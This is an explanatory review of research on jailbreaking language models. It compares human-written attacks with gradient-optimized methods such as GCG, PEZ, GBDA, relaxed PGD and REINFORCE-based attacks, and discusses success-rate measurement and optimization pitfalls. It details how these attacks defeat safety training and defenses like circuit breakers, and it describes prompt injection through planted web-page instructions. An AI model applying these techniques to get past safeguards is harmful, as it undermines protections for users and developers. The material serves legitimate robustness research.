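# Why hand-crafted attacks on language models often beat gradient-optimized ones

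## What the attacks are and what is being compared

Companies train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, and people have looked for inputs that get around this training for as long as the chatbots have existed. Some of these inputs are ordinary prose written by people, and others are generated by optimization programs and look like noise. Against language models, the handwritten inputs often work better. In image recognition, the older field from which most of the programs descend, optimization beats human attackers so easily that hardly anyone considers them.

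### Tokens, embeddings and refusals

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary ("pancake" might become "pan" and "cake"). The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and does all later computation on these lists. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns, for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next.

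A token can also be written as a "one-hot" vector with V entries, which has a 1 at the token's own position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding. Because multiplication is smooth, one can use calculus to estimate how the output would change if the 1 shrank a little and another entry grew, even though no text corresponds to nine tenths of one token and one tenth of another. The embeddings of real tokens are isolated points in a space of many dimensions. Someone running the model on their own computer can feed it any vector in that space, while someone typing into a chat window can reach only those points.

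A model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives, including abuse. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual remedies. Instruction tuning trains the model further on tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes it toward answers that human raters prefer. Models learn to refuse requests during this further training. Neither technique is designed to delete what the model learned earlier, so an attacker still has something to extract.

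Suppose a cooking chatbot has learned to refuse all requests for pancake recipes. A jailbreak is an input that makes it give the recipe anyway, and the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a planted instruction to recommend a certain brand of flour, and the chatbot recommends the flour. Carlini and colleagues distinguish malicious users from malicious third parties, as does *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

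Not everyone uses the words this way. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) treats jailbreaking as one category of prompt injection. The US standards agency NIST did the same in a report on attacks, and the programmer Simon Willison, in *adversarial machine learning*, called that a misclassification. *SoK*, a survey of 116 attacks by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), separates how an attack enters from what it is for, and counts an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past a safety policy, so the flour example would not qualify.

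### Why programs beat people on images

An adversarial image is a real picture with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier get it wrong, though the picture still looks natural. The problem is still open, and papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continue to study it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found such images by optimization, and its comparison with random noise shows how much the optimization matters. When random noise with a standard deviation of 1 was added to pictures of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimized changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%.

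*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain how tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel moves by a tiny amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the sum shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. For a digit image of 784 pixels, with ε = 0.01 and weights of size 0.5, the shift is about 3.9. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.14.

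Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the classifier is, and its gradient with respect to the pixels gives the direction to move each one. A single step in the direction of the gradient's sign is often enough. With ε = 0.25, this made a simple digit classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. An ε of 0.007, the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, changed a much larger network's label for a photograph.

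A person can contribute little to this attack, which requires choosing the right direction for thousands of invisible pixel changes at once. Nasr and colleagues recall that algorithms that need little compute, such as projected gradient descent (many small gradient steps, with a correction whenever the change grows too large), broke defenses far more effectively than any human could. The problem was also unusually tidy. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the attacker had a single number to maximize, that a limit such as 8/255 per pixel bounded the change, and that the attacker could compute gradients all the way back to the input.

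When researchers began attacking language models, according to Nasr and colleagues, they approached the task as if it were a vision problem. The early results were poor. Carlini and colleagues used two text optimizers, ARCA and GBDA, to alter up to 30 tokens and tried to make Vicuna, an open chat model, produce toxic words. ARCA succeeded in 6 to 8% of cases and GBDA in 0 to 1%.

That could have meant that Vicuna was robust. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built a set of puzzles for GPT-2, a small older model, each with a solution already found by brute force. ARCA solved 11% of them and GBDA 3%, so the optimizers missed most of the solutions. The team then attacked chat models that accept pictures. These models convert an image into vectors and pass them to the language model alongside the token embeddings, which gives the attacker a continuous input. The attack succeeded every time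 on all four systems tested. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better optimizer would do the same with text alone.

Zou and colleagues published a stronger text optimizer the next month. Their Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) forced Vicuna to output an exact target string in 88 of 100 cases. In other respects, the analogy with computer vision was weaker. That September, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) still estimated that attacking a language model took several orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in other domains, and left open whether anyone could build text optimizers good enough to make the field resemble computer vision again. In 2025 Rando and colleagues wrote that the best attacks on language models often come from human experts and that optimization cannot find them. They attribute this to the discrete input and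 to two problems that better optimization would not solve: no formula defines "harmful", and nothing bounds the attack. An image attacker has to leave the picture looking the same, whereas a jailbreaker can write anything, including a story, a false pretext or a long conversation, which people have practised all their lives.

### Two ways of sorting the attacks

Most surveys classify attacks along one main dimension. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) is more useful for comparison because its taxonomy of automated attacks separates gradient methods, evolutionary search and refinement by another language model. These categories differ in what guides the attacker's changes. A comparison also needs a separate column for what the attacker changes.

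| Attack | What changes | What guides the change |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | Free vectors that stand in place of tokens | Gradients |
| PEZ | Vectors, which the method moves to the nearest real tokens | Gradients |
| GBDA (Gradient-Based Distributional Attack) | A set of probabilities over tokens at each position | Gradients |
| GCG | Tokens, usually in a suffix after the request | Gradients to shortlist replacements, then the model's own scores to choose one |
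| Random search | A few randomly chosen tokens in a suffix | Scores: a change stays if the wanted opening of the answer becomes more probable |
| PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) | The wording of the whole prompt | Another model, which revises the prompt after each reply |
| TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) | The wording of the whole prompt, in several branches at once | One model that proposes versions and another that discards the weak ones |
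| Template | The text around the request, which stays the same from one request to the next | A person, in advance |
| Live human attacker | Whole messages, often over several turns | A person who reads each reply |

GCG is both a discrete attack and a gradient attack, though the two are often contrasted. It tries only real tokens, but uses gradients to decide which ones to try. Gradients also guide the optimization of soft prompts, so comparing GCG with a soft prompt shows how much the restriction to real tokens limits an attack. Random search is a better comparison for testing the gradients themselves, because both methods swap tokens in a suffix and check the model's scores, but only GCG uses gradients. Human attacks differ from GCG in what guides the search, in the unit of text changed, in whether the result reads as language, and often in the number of turns, so a human beating GCG does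 not by itself show that gradients were the problem.

Methods in the same row of the table can still perform differently. AutoPrompt, an older algorithm, also uses gradients to swap tokens, but it scored 25% on the test where GCG scored 88%. According to Zou and colleagues, the important difference is that AutoPrompt picks one position in the text before looking for a replacement, while GCG considers all positions together. PEZ and GBDA produced no exact matches on that test.

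Researchers sometimes mix up these categories. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers random search in its section on gradient-based attacks, although random search needs no gradients. Two different algorithms are called AutoDAN, one that uses gradients to write a readable suffix and one that evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. *Silencing the Guardrails* (2026) credits the genetic algorithm to the paper on the gradient method.

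### What the attacker can see, and what it costs

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute any gradient. At the next level, the attacker can only send inputs but sees the probabilities of the possible output tokens. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the generated text. Soft prompts, PEZ, GBDA and GCG need the weights, and random search needs the probabilities. PAIR, TAP, templates and human attackers need only the generated text, so when they beat the other attacks, they do so with less information.

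These levels of access overlap a little. An attacker without the weights of a commercial model can run GCG on an open model and paste the resulting prompt into the commercial one, so *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) counts such prompts among a text-only attacker's tools. Text-only access also varies. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, note that a programming interface, unlike a chat window, may let users edit the model's earlier replies.

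Li and colleagues exclude soft prompts from their comparison, classing them as attacks that modify the model's internals. That is debatable, because a soft prompt supplies an input that nobody could type but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Effort is harder to compare than access. Nasr and colleagues calculate that GCG uses 256,000 queries to optimize a 20-token suffix (500 steps of 512 queries each). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports that PAIR needs 34 seconds and about three cents on average to find a successful jailbreak. Li and colleagues gave each human attacker up to 30 minutes per request on their main benchmark. There is no agreed way to convert between these budgets, and most comparisons give each attack its usual one.

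### Attack success rate

Nearly all the evidence is reported as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as decided by a judge. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or, most often now, another language model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the name is misleading, because a request counts as a success if it eventually yields a harmful answer, however many attempts it takes.

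The number of attempts can decide the outcome. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, then 392 tries give at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues picked 392 because an earlier paper had sampled that many answers per request for its own method and taken the best, but had sampled one answer for GCG. That paper reported success rates of 89% for its method and 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's small chat model of 2023. They sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting and obtained a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in a previous evaluation had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Some of the requests were also barely harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), which inflates every figure in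 such a test.

The judge's errors do not cancel out either. If an attack truly succeeds on a share α of requests, its expected measured ASR is α times the judge's true positive rate plus (1 − α) times its false positive rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally vulnerable, at 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. They suspect that judge errors also distort comparisons between types of attack, because gibberish suffixes may confuse a model into rambling answers that judges mistake for compliance. This would inflate the measured ASR of gradient-optimized attacks. If hand-crafted attacks still score higher under such a judge, the true gap is probably wider than the reported one.

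### Two questions

Where human attacks do beat gradient-optimized ones, the gap could have several explanations. The optimizer could be failing to find good token sequences that exist, as happened on Carlini and colleagues' puzzles. It could also be optimizing for the wrong target, or finding prompts that exploit the quirks of one model and fail on the next. These explanations lead to different predictions, for instance about what a faster optimizer would achieve.

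The other concerns defense. Attacks on embeddings take little compute and rarely fail, which makes them attractive for testing and training models. However, a model that withstands perturbed embeddings may still fail on real text. Every text is a sequence of embeddings, so a model that resisted all possible vectors would resist all possible texts. But a test covers only the vectors that an optimizer finds, often within a set distance of the original request. A three-page story that leads up to a pancake recipe is far from the sentence that asks for one, so the test can miss it.

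## Optimization analysis: why gradients are a poor guide to token choices

### The problem and its size

Before an attacker can use gradients, the jailbreak has to become a minimization problem. The usual approach is to choose a target reply that the model would normally refuse to give, and to search for an input that makes this reply as probable as possible. Let x be the input, part of which the attacker controls, and let y₁, …, y_H be the tokens of the target y. The model gives the target the probability

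p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})

and the attacker searches for the string with the lowest loss, L(x) = −log p(y | x). The loss is 0 if the model is certain to give the target, and it grows as the target becomes less probable. For example, if the target has five tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.8, the whole target has a probability of 0.33 and the loss is 1.1.

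The target is normally just the opening of an answer, such as "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes". Zou and colleagues did not use a complete answer because it would tie the attack to one wording when many would work, and it would fit only one request. The single word "Sure" is too short a target, because a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke also makes "Sure" likely. The target therefore has to repeat the request. Zou and colleagues expected that a model that had started an answer this way would usually finish it.

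A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible forms. Changing only one token of an existing suffix still allows 20 × 31,999, or about 640,000, possibilities. Testing them all to find the best single-token change would take two and a half times as many model runs as a complete GCG attack.

Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Functional Homotopy* that the general problem is NP-hard, so no fast method solves every case of it unless P = NP. They showed that a two-layer network can encode a logical formula, so that finding the right input amounts to satisfying the formula. This proof concerns the worst case over all possible networks, and a trained chat model may well have structure that makes the search easier. Wang and colleagues went on to look for such structure.

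### First-order error

With a gradient, an attacker can estimate the loss of all 640,000 swaps after running the model forward once and backward once. The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write it out for a token with embedding e and a possible replacement with embedding e′:

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + ∇L(e) · (e′ − e)

A gradient-based estimate is accurate for short moves and less accurate for longer ones. Someone attacking an image can keep the change to each pixel small, but someone attacking text has to move all the way to another token, however far away it is.

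A one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an embedding is a single number e, the loss is 1 + e + 0.5e², and the current token is at e = 0, where the slope is 1. Two other tokens are available, at e = −1 and e = −3.

| Position of the token | Loss predicted from the gradient | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (current) | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −3 | −2 | 2.5 |

Swapping in the token at −3 would more than double the loss, even though it is the best choice when tokens are ranked by gradient. The gradient-based estimate of its loss is −2, which is impossible because it would require a probability greater than 1. The estimate's error is 0.5e², where e is the distance moved, so it grows with the square of the distance. For a pixel-sized move to −0.01 on the same curve, the estimated loss is 0.99 and the actual loss is 0.99005.

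The attacker can correct the ranking by running the model on both candidates, which gives 0.5 and 2.5, and choosing the token at −1. This works only if the shortlist includes that token, and a one-token shortlist would contain only the token at −3.

Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, which adds another source of error. The dot product in the estimate multiplies the length of the gradient, the length of the move, and the cosine of the angle between them. A move of length 5 at a poor angle (cosine 0.3) therefore outranks a move of length 1 in exactly the right direction, by 1.5 to 1. Yet the straight-line estimate is much less reliable for the longer move. Xu and colleagues' attack first shortlists tokens by angle and only then considers the length of the move. They report that this raised the success rate and reduced the number of steps.

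### How GCG uses the gradient

GCG starts from a meaningless suffix, typically 20 exclamation marks, and repeats four operations 500 times:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each position of the suffix. This gives an estimate for every possible swap.
2. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which makes a shortlist of 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps.
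3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlist and run the model on each of the resulting strings.
4. Adopt the string with the lowest true loss.

GCG adopts the best of the 512 strings even if it is worse than the current one, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. To find a suffix that works for many requests, Zou and colleagues sum the gradients and losses over the requests, and add a new request only when the suffix works for the earlier ones.

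*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much checking the true loss helps. It replaced the gradient with a quick estimate, computed by linear regression from values inside the model, and tested this on embedding-space attacks, which follow the gradient without comparing candidates. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, attacks using exact gradients succeeded on 12.6% of requests after one step and 35.6% after ten. Attacks using estimated gradients succeeded on 6.8% after one step and 3.9% after ten, so following a bad direction for longer did not help. The paper also used the estimates in GCG, where a wrong estimate should do less damage because GCG checks each candidate's true loss before swapping a token.

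### How good the shortlist is

Wang and colleagues tested how well GCG's gradients predict the loss from each token choice. They took 20 harmful requests, chose four suffix positions for each, and tried every token in the vocabulary at each position (32,000 tokens for three of the models and 128,256 for Llama 3). They compared the ranking by true loss with the ranking by gradient, using an overlap score between 0 and 1 that gives more weight to the top of the lists. Random rankings scored about 0.50, and the gradient rankings scored between 0.503 and 0.517. For adversarial images, the score is usually above 0.90.

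Even a weak gradient signal can still help GCG, because it tests 512 candidates at a time. If one swap in 1,000 lowers the loss, a random draw of 512 swaps has a 40% chance of containing at least one good swap. If drawing from the gradient's shortlist doubles the share of good swaps to one in 500, the chance rises to 64%.

Wang and colleagues also compared GCG with a search that picks replacement tokens at random. After 1,000 steps, GCG had succeeded on 63.5% of requests on Llama 2 and 59% on Llama 3, compared with 37.5% and 47% for the random search. However, each GCG step took 85% longer, so 500 GCG steps took about as long as 925 random ones. When given roughly equal time, the two methods were close on Llama 3 (44.5% for GCG, 47% for random search), but GCG was still ahead on Llama 2 (53.5% to 37.5%). Even this comparison may overstate the gradient's benefit, because the random search,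 as Wang and colleagues describe it, chooses one position before trying replacements, and the same restriction made AutoPrompt much weaker than GCG.

If the gradient is inaccurate, one can try to correct it. In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue that GCG needs so many candidates only because its estimates are poor. If the estimates were perfect, it could use the top-ranked swap. They looked at how the gradient travels back through the model. Each block of a language model computes a correction and adds it to the block's input, so the gradient can pass either straight through the addition, along the skip connection, or through the module that computes the correction.

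On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradient contributions from the two routes pointed in partly opposite directions in most blocks. To see which route mattered more, Li, Guo and colleagues changed a random token in a finished attack, recorded the resulting internal states, and copied them into the original run one route at a time. States from the skip connections affected the loss much more than states from the modules. When the team halved the gradient from the modules, the share of requests for which the model produced the exact target rose from 54% to 72%, and the ASR rose from 38% to 62%. Adding a second technique from research on image classifiers raised these figures to 87% and 68%, without noticeable extra computation. The suffixes were optimized separately for each request. The tokens were as discrete as before, so a good part of GCG's weakness on this model came from a poor gradient estimate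 that the attacker could improve.

Functional homotopy, the method after which Wang and colleagues named their paper, doesn't use token gradients. It applies gradient descent to the model's weights, where it works well because weights, unlike tokens, are continuous. The attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model to be less and less safe, saving versions along the way, and then finds a suffix that works on the least safe version, which is easy. That suffix becomes the starting point for attacking a slightly safer version, and so on back to the original model. The search at each stage swaps tokens at random. After 1,000 steps, this succeeded on 99.5% of requests on Llama 2 and 76.5% on Llama 3, far above both GCG and plain random search. The target was still an affirmative opening, so the gain came from better starting suffixes. On Llama 2, effective suffixes existed for nearly all the requests,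 and GCG had missed more than a third of them.

### Moving between tokens and rounding

GCG swaps tokens and tests the results. An attack can instead adjust continuous values, as attacks on images do, and convert the result into text afterwards. Each step then takes much less compute because there are no candidates to test, but the conversion can stop the attack from working.

GBDA, the distributional attack, optimizes a table of scores Θ, with one score for each token at each position. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, turn the scores at position i into weights that add up to 1:

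π_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij) / T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv) / T)

Here g is random noise and T is a temperature. When T is small, one token gets nearly all the weight, and the noise changes which token that is from sample to sample. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, Σ_j π_ij e_j, which changes smoothly with Θ, so the attacker can use ordinary gradient descent. After optimizing, the attacker draws real tokens with the probabilities that Θ implies. Guo and colleagues note that some draws fail even after a successful optimization because the loss is only an approximation. They therefore keep drawing until one works or they reach a limit.

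An average of "pan" and "cake" may have an effect that neither token has. Uncertainty also accumulates over a suffix. If each of 20 positions gives its best token a probability of 0.9, a sampled suffix contains all 20 best tokens only 12% of the time. GBDA still worked well on text classifiers, reducing the accuracy of BERT, an older language model, at sorting news articles by topic from 95.1% to 2.5%. That task is easier than a jailbreak because any wrong label counts as a success, whereas the usual jailbreak loss requires a particular sequence of words.

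PEZ, introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), keeps a continuous vector for each position. At every step it copies the vector, moves the copy to the nearest real token, and computes the gradient there. It then applies this gradient to the original vector. The idea comes from methods for training networks whose weights can take only a few values.

This helps because small steps can add up. If tokens are at 0 and 10 on a line and each gradient step has length 1, a method that rounds after every step goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 forever. PEZ keeps the unrounded vector, which reaches 6 after six steps, where the nearest token is the one at 10. But all six steps used the slope at 0, so PEZ chooses the token at 10 without any information about the loss there. It also doesn't compare the true losses of candidates, as GCG does with 512 of them.

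Wen and colleagues used PEZ mainly to find text descriptions that make an image generator imitate a given picture. Eight tokens did almost as well as a captioning tool that used about 77. Similarity to a picture is a matter of degree, so many descriptions are good enough. The jailbreak task, where both PEZ and GBDA failed to force a single exact string, allows much less deviation from the target.

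*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of rounding more closely. The attack aimed to make models that reason step by step go on reasoning forever, rather than to jailbreak them, by encouraging words like "Wait" and "But" at the end of each step. The researchers optimized a single vector and placed it before maths problems. One model, R1-Llama, then hit the 4,000-token limit on all 50 test problems, compared with 2% of them normally. When the researchers replaced the vector with the nearest real token, the attack's loss returned to about its level before optimization.

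Zhang and colleagues tried several remedies. They added random noise during the optimization so that the vector would still work when displaced. The optimization converged even when the noise was ten times as large as the typical spread of the model's embedding values, but the rounded version still failed. They also tried rounding every 300 steps and continuing from there. The loss recovered after each rounding, but the next one raised it by about as much again. Other ways of measuring distance did not help. They finally gave up on finding text and overwrote the embedding of an existing token in the model itself, which only someone who distributes the model can do.

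A single vector can be converted to text only by replacing it with one of the tokens in the vocabulary. There may be no token with the same effect, in which case a better search would not have found one. A successful attack with vectors therefore does not imply that a text of the same length can have the same effect.

### A relaxation that works

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) showed that continuous methods can compete on text, although the poor results of GBDA and PEZ had suggested otherwise. Its method also gives each token a weight at each position, but it updates the weights directly and then corrects them in two ways.

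The gradient step can leave weights that do not add up to 1, so the first correction moves them to the nearest valid set. For three tokens with weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 after the step, it subtracts 0.15 from each and sets negative results to 0, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. This removes the third token from the mixture, whereas in GBDA every token always keeps some weight. The second correction limits how spread out the weights are, measured as 1 minus the sum of their squares (0 for a single token, 0.375 in this example). If they are too spread out, it moves the mixture toward fewer tokens. In one run on Falcon, another open model, the two corrections reduced the number of tokens in the mixture at each position from about 65,000 to about 10.

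After every step, the method also takes the highest-weighted token at each position, runs the model on the resulting text, and keeps the best text so far. It therefore computes true losses, as GCG does, but for only one candidate per step.

On Vicuna, the method had an ASR of 87% after 60 seconds per request, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. Across the three models tested, it matched GCG's results up to ten times faster. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to how they represent the mixture. The limit on spread and the option to vary the suffix length made less difference. The average loss was between 0.078 and 0.092 whether or not they were used, with standard errors of about 0.01.

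However, Vicuna is an easy target. GCG reached 83% after only about 18 of its usual 500 steps, based on the reported speed of 0.3 steps per second. Success was judged using a list of phrases. The other two models were versions of Falcon. A year later, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of both methods on five models in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. The relaxed method did worse than GCG on Llama 2 (17% against 32%), better on Llama 3 (57% against 35%), and about as well or somewhat worse on the rest. The comparison is not exact, because the relaxed method had 50 tokens and GCG had 20. Still, relaxed gradient descent is a serious competitor to discrete search, and GBDA and PEZ failed partly because of those particular algorithms.

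### The wrong target

Even if an optimizer always found the string with the lowest loss, the attack could still fail. The loss measures how likely the model is to begin its response a certain way, but the attacker wants a complete answer.

Suppose that with suffix A, the cooking chatbot opens with "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes" 60% of the time, but nearly always then recommends a good café, and gives a recipe in only 3% of cases. With suffix B, it uses that opening only 1% of the time, but gives a recipe in different wording half the time. The loss is 0.5 for A and 4.6 for B, so GCG would keep A.

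This happens with real models. Geisler and colleagues show a GCG attack on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B that raised the probability of the target opening above 60%, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. Xu and colleagues describe answers that start with the target and then refuse, and others that name a dangerous piece of code and then write a safe version. Wang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned toward the fixed opening tend to give that sentence as their entire answer, which a judge could reject. A harmful answer also doesn't need the opening, since Geisler and colleagues found answers that begin with a refusal and then supply the harmful content.

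Researchers who test defenses for image classifiers call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. They regard inconsistent losses as a common reason why weak defenses look strong. A loss that targets the fixed opening is inconsistent. Developers also know that attackers target this opening, so they may train the model to avoid it while leaving other ways to get the same content open.

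Xu and colleagues patch the target by adding a penalty for refusals that follow the opening. Once the opening appears, they also penalize whatever harmless continuation the model currently gives. Their attack succeeded on every request to three older models, including Llama 2, where they measured a 54% success rate for GCG. I-GCG, an earlier variant that uses different openings and an improved search, also succeeded on every request to these models, so the results don't establish which patch is better.

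### Optimizing for the judge's verdict

The 2025 paper by Geisler and colleagues replaces the fixed target with the thing the attacker actually wants. For a given input x, the model can give many answers y, each with some probability. A judge model assigns each answer a score R(y) between 0 and 1 for how harmful it is. The attack maximizes the average score:

Σ_y p(y | x) × R(y)

If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this sum is the probability of getting a harmful answer. The fixed opening is the special case in which the attacker considers only one answer and gives it a score of 1.

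There are too many possible answers to sum over, so the attack uses a small sample. It applies REINFORCE, a 1992 reinforcement learning method, which weights each sampled answer by its score minus the average score of the others. If four answers have scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first gets a weight of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and each of the rest gets 0.1 − 0.37 = −0.27. The attack then favors inputs that make the first answer more probable and the others less probable. A small adjustment keeps the weights from all being zero when the answers score the same.

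At the start of an attack, almost every answer from a well-trained model is a refusal, so the search has no harmful answer to optimize toward. Geisler and colleagues therefore build the sample from the old fixed opening, one random answer, the model's most probable answer, and, once the attack has produced any harmful answers, the most probable of those. On Llama 3, adding a random answer to the fixed opening made no real difference. Adding the harmful answer raised the ASR from 34% to 56%, and also adding the model's most probable answer raised it to 73%.

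The rest of GCG and relaxed projected gradient descent (PGD) stays the same. The results on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, were as follows.

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, REINFORCE | Relaxed PGD, fixed opening | Relaxed PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
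| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

An attack that optimizes for a judge might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the GCG experiments, the same judge guided the attack and scored the results, so exploiting its mistakes could account for some of the gain. In the PGD experiments, a different judge guided the attack, and the ASR still rose by 7 to 30 points on four of the five models, but by only 5 points on Llama 2.

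The difference was largest on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defense that trains the model to produce incoherent text when it begins to generate harmful content. GCG with the fixed opening succeeded on 2% of requests, openings tailored to the model without REINFORCE on 14%, and REINFORCE on 23%. REINFORCE reached 50% when it could start from harmful answers that the undefended model had already given. That figure covers only requests on which the attack had worked against the undefended model, so it corresponds to a success rate of about 36% across all requests, which still shows the defense to be much weaker than the 2% result suggested.

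More computation did not overcome the weakness of the fixed opening as a target. Geisler and colleagues ran ordinary GCG on Llama 3 for up to 5,000 steps, ten times the usual number, and REINFORCE still did better at most running times. In one successful attack, the fixed opening became more probable at first, then less probable after the model had started to give harmful answers of a different kind.

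A person trying jailbreaks in a chat window can test only a few dozen prompts but judges each one by the model's answer, as PAIR and TAP do. GCG with a fixed opening doesn't evaluate any answers during its search.

### How much each fault explains

The failures in the exact-string test by Zou and colleagues were failures of search, not of the objective, because the loss measured exactly what counted as success. GCG failed 43% of the time on Llama 2 and 12% of the time on Vicuna. PEZ and GBDA ended with losses between 2.3 and 5.0, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for GCG.

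The same paper contains another sign that GCG overlooks solutions. On Llama 2, suffixes that GCG optimized for one request at a time worked for 56% of requests. A single suffix that it optimized for 25 requests together worked for 84% of 100 new ones. The two tests used different requests, but this one suffix would probably have worked for many requests on which the individual searches failed.

The improved attack from Li, Guo and colleagues made Llama 2 produce the exact target opening for 87% of requests, but a judge found harmful answers for only 68%. For at least 19% of requests, therefore, the search achieved its objective but the attack still failed. For ordinary GCG, the corresponding figures were 54% and 38%, so this happened for at least 16% of requests. Its remaining failures were mostly cases where it had not found a way to produce the target opening. On this model, search was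 the larger problem for ordinary GCG, and the objective became the main obstacle as search improved.

The balance was different on Llama 3, where the score used to choose among swaps mattered more than how they were proposed. Geisler and colleagues varied these two parts of GCG separately. When they proposed swaps at random and chose by the REINFORCE score, the attack beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Gradients still helped, since random proposals did worse than gradient proposals under either way of choosing. But with 512 candidates per step, crude proposals were good enough, and it hardly mattered whether the gradient came from the fixed opening or from REINFORCE, as long as the REINFORCE score was used to choose.

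Recent work on greedy selection has also found that search and scoring both matter. GCG keeps one candidate suffix at each step and discards the other 511, including any that would have led to better results later. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead spend the usual 500 steps on ten separate runs of 30 steps and then 50 more steps on each of four suffixes selected from those runs. They also criticize averaging the losses when one suffix has to work for many requests. A request's loss does not drop to zero when the attack on it succeeds, so the optimizer can keep improving easy cases at the expense of hard ones.

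Suppose the model complies whenever the loss is below 1. A suffix with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.2 on three requests averages 0.8 and succeeds twice, while a suffix with a loss of 0.9 on each averages 0.9 but succeeds on all three. Xiao and colleagues therefore count how many requests have a loss below a threshold, and give extra weight to the requests with the highest losses.

With both changes, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. When Xiao and colleagues kept the short runs but picked the final suffix by average loss, the rate was only 55%. The broader search had produced better suffixes, but selecting by average loss often missed them.

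## Benchmark comparisons: which attacks succeed on the same models

GCG misses many good suffixes and often optimizes for the wrong thing, but human-written attacks could still be worse. Comparing the two requires running both on the same models, with the same requests and the same judge, which few researchers had done before 2024. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) counted at least nine different test setups in earlier papers, which overlapped so little that nobody could rank the attacks from the published figures. Papers also differed in how many tokens the model could write before the judge scored the answer, and that choice alone changed success rates by up to 30%.

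### The HarmBench comparison

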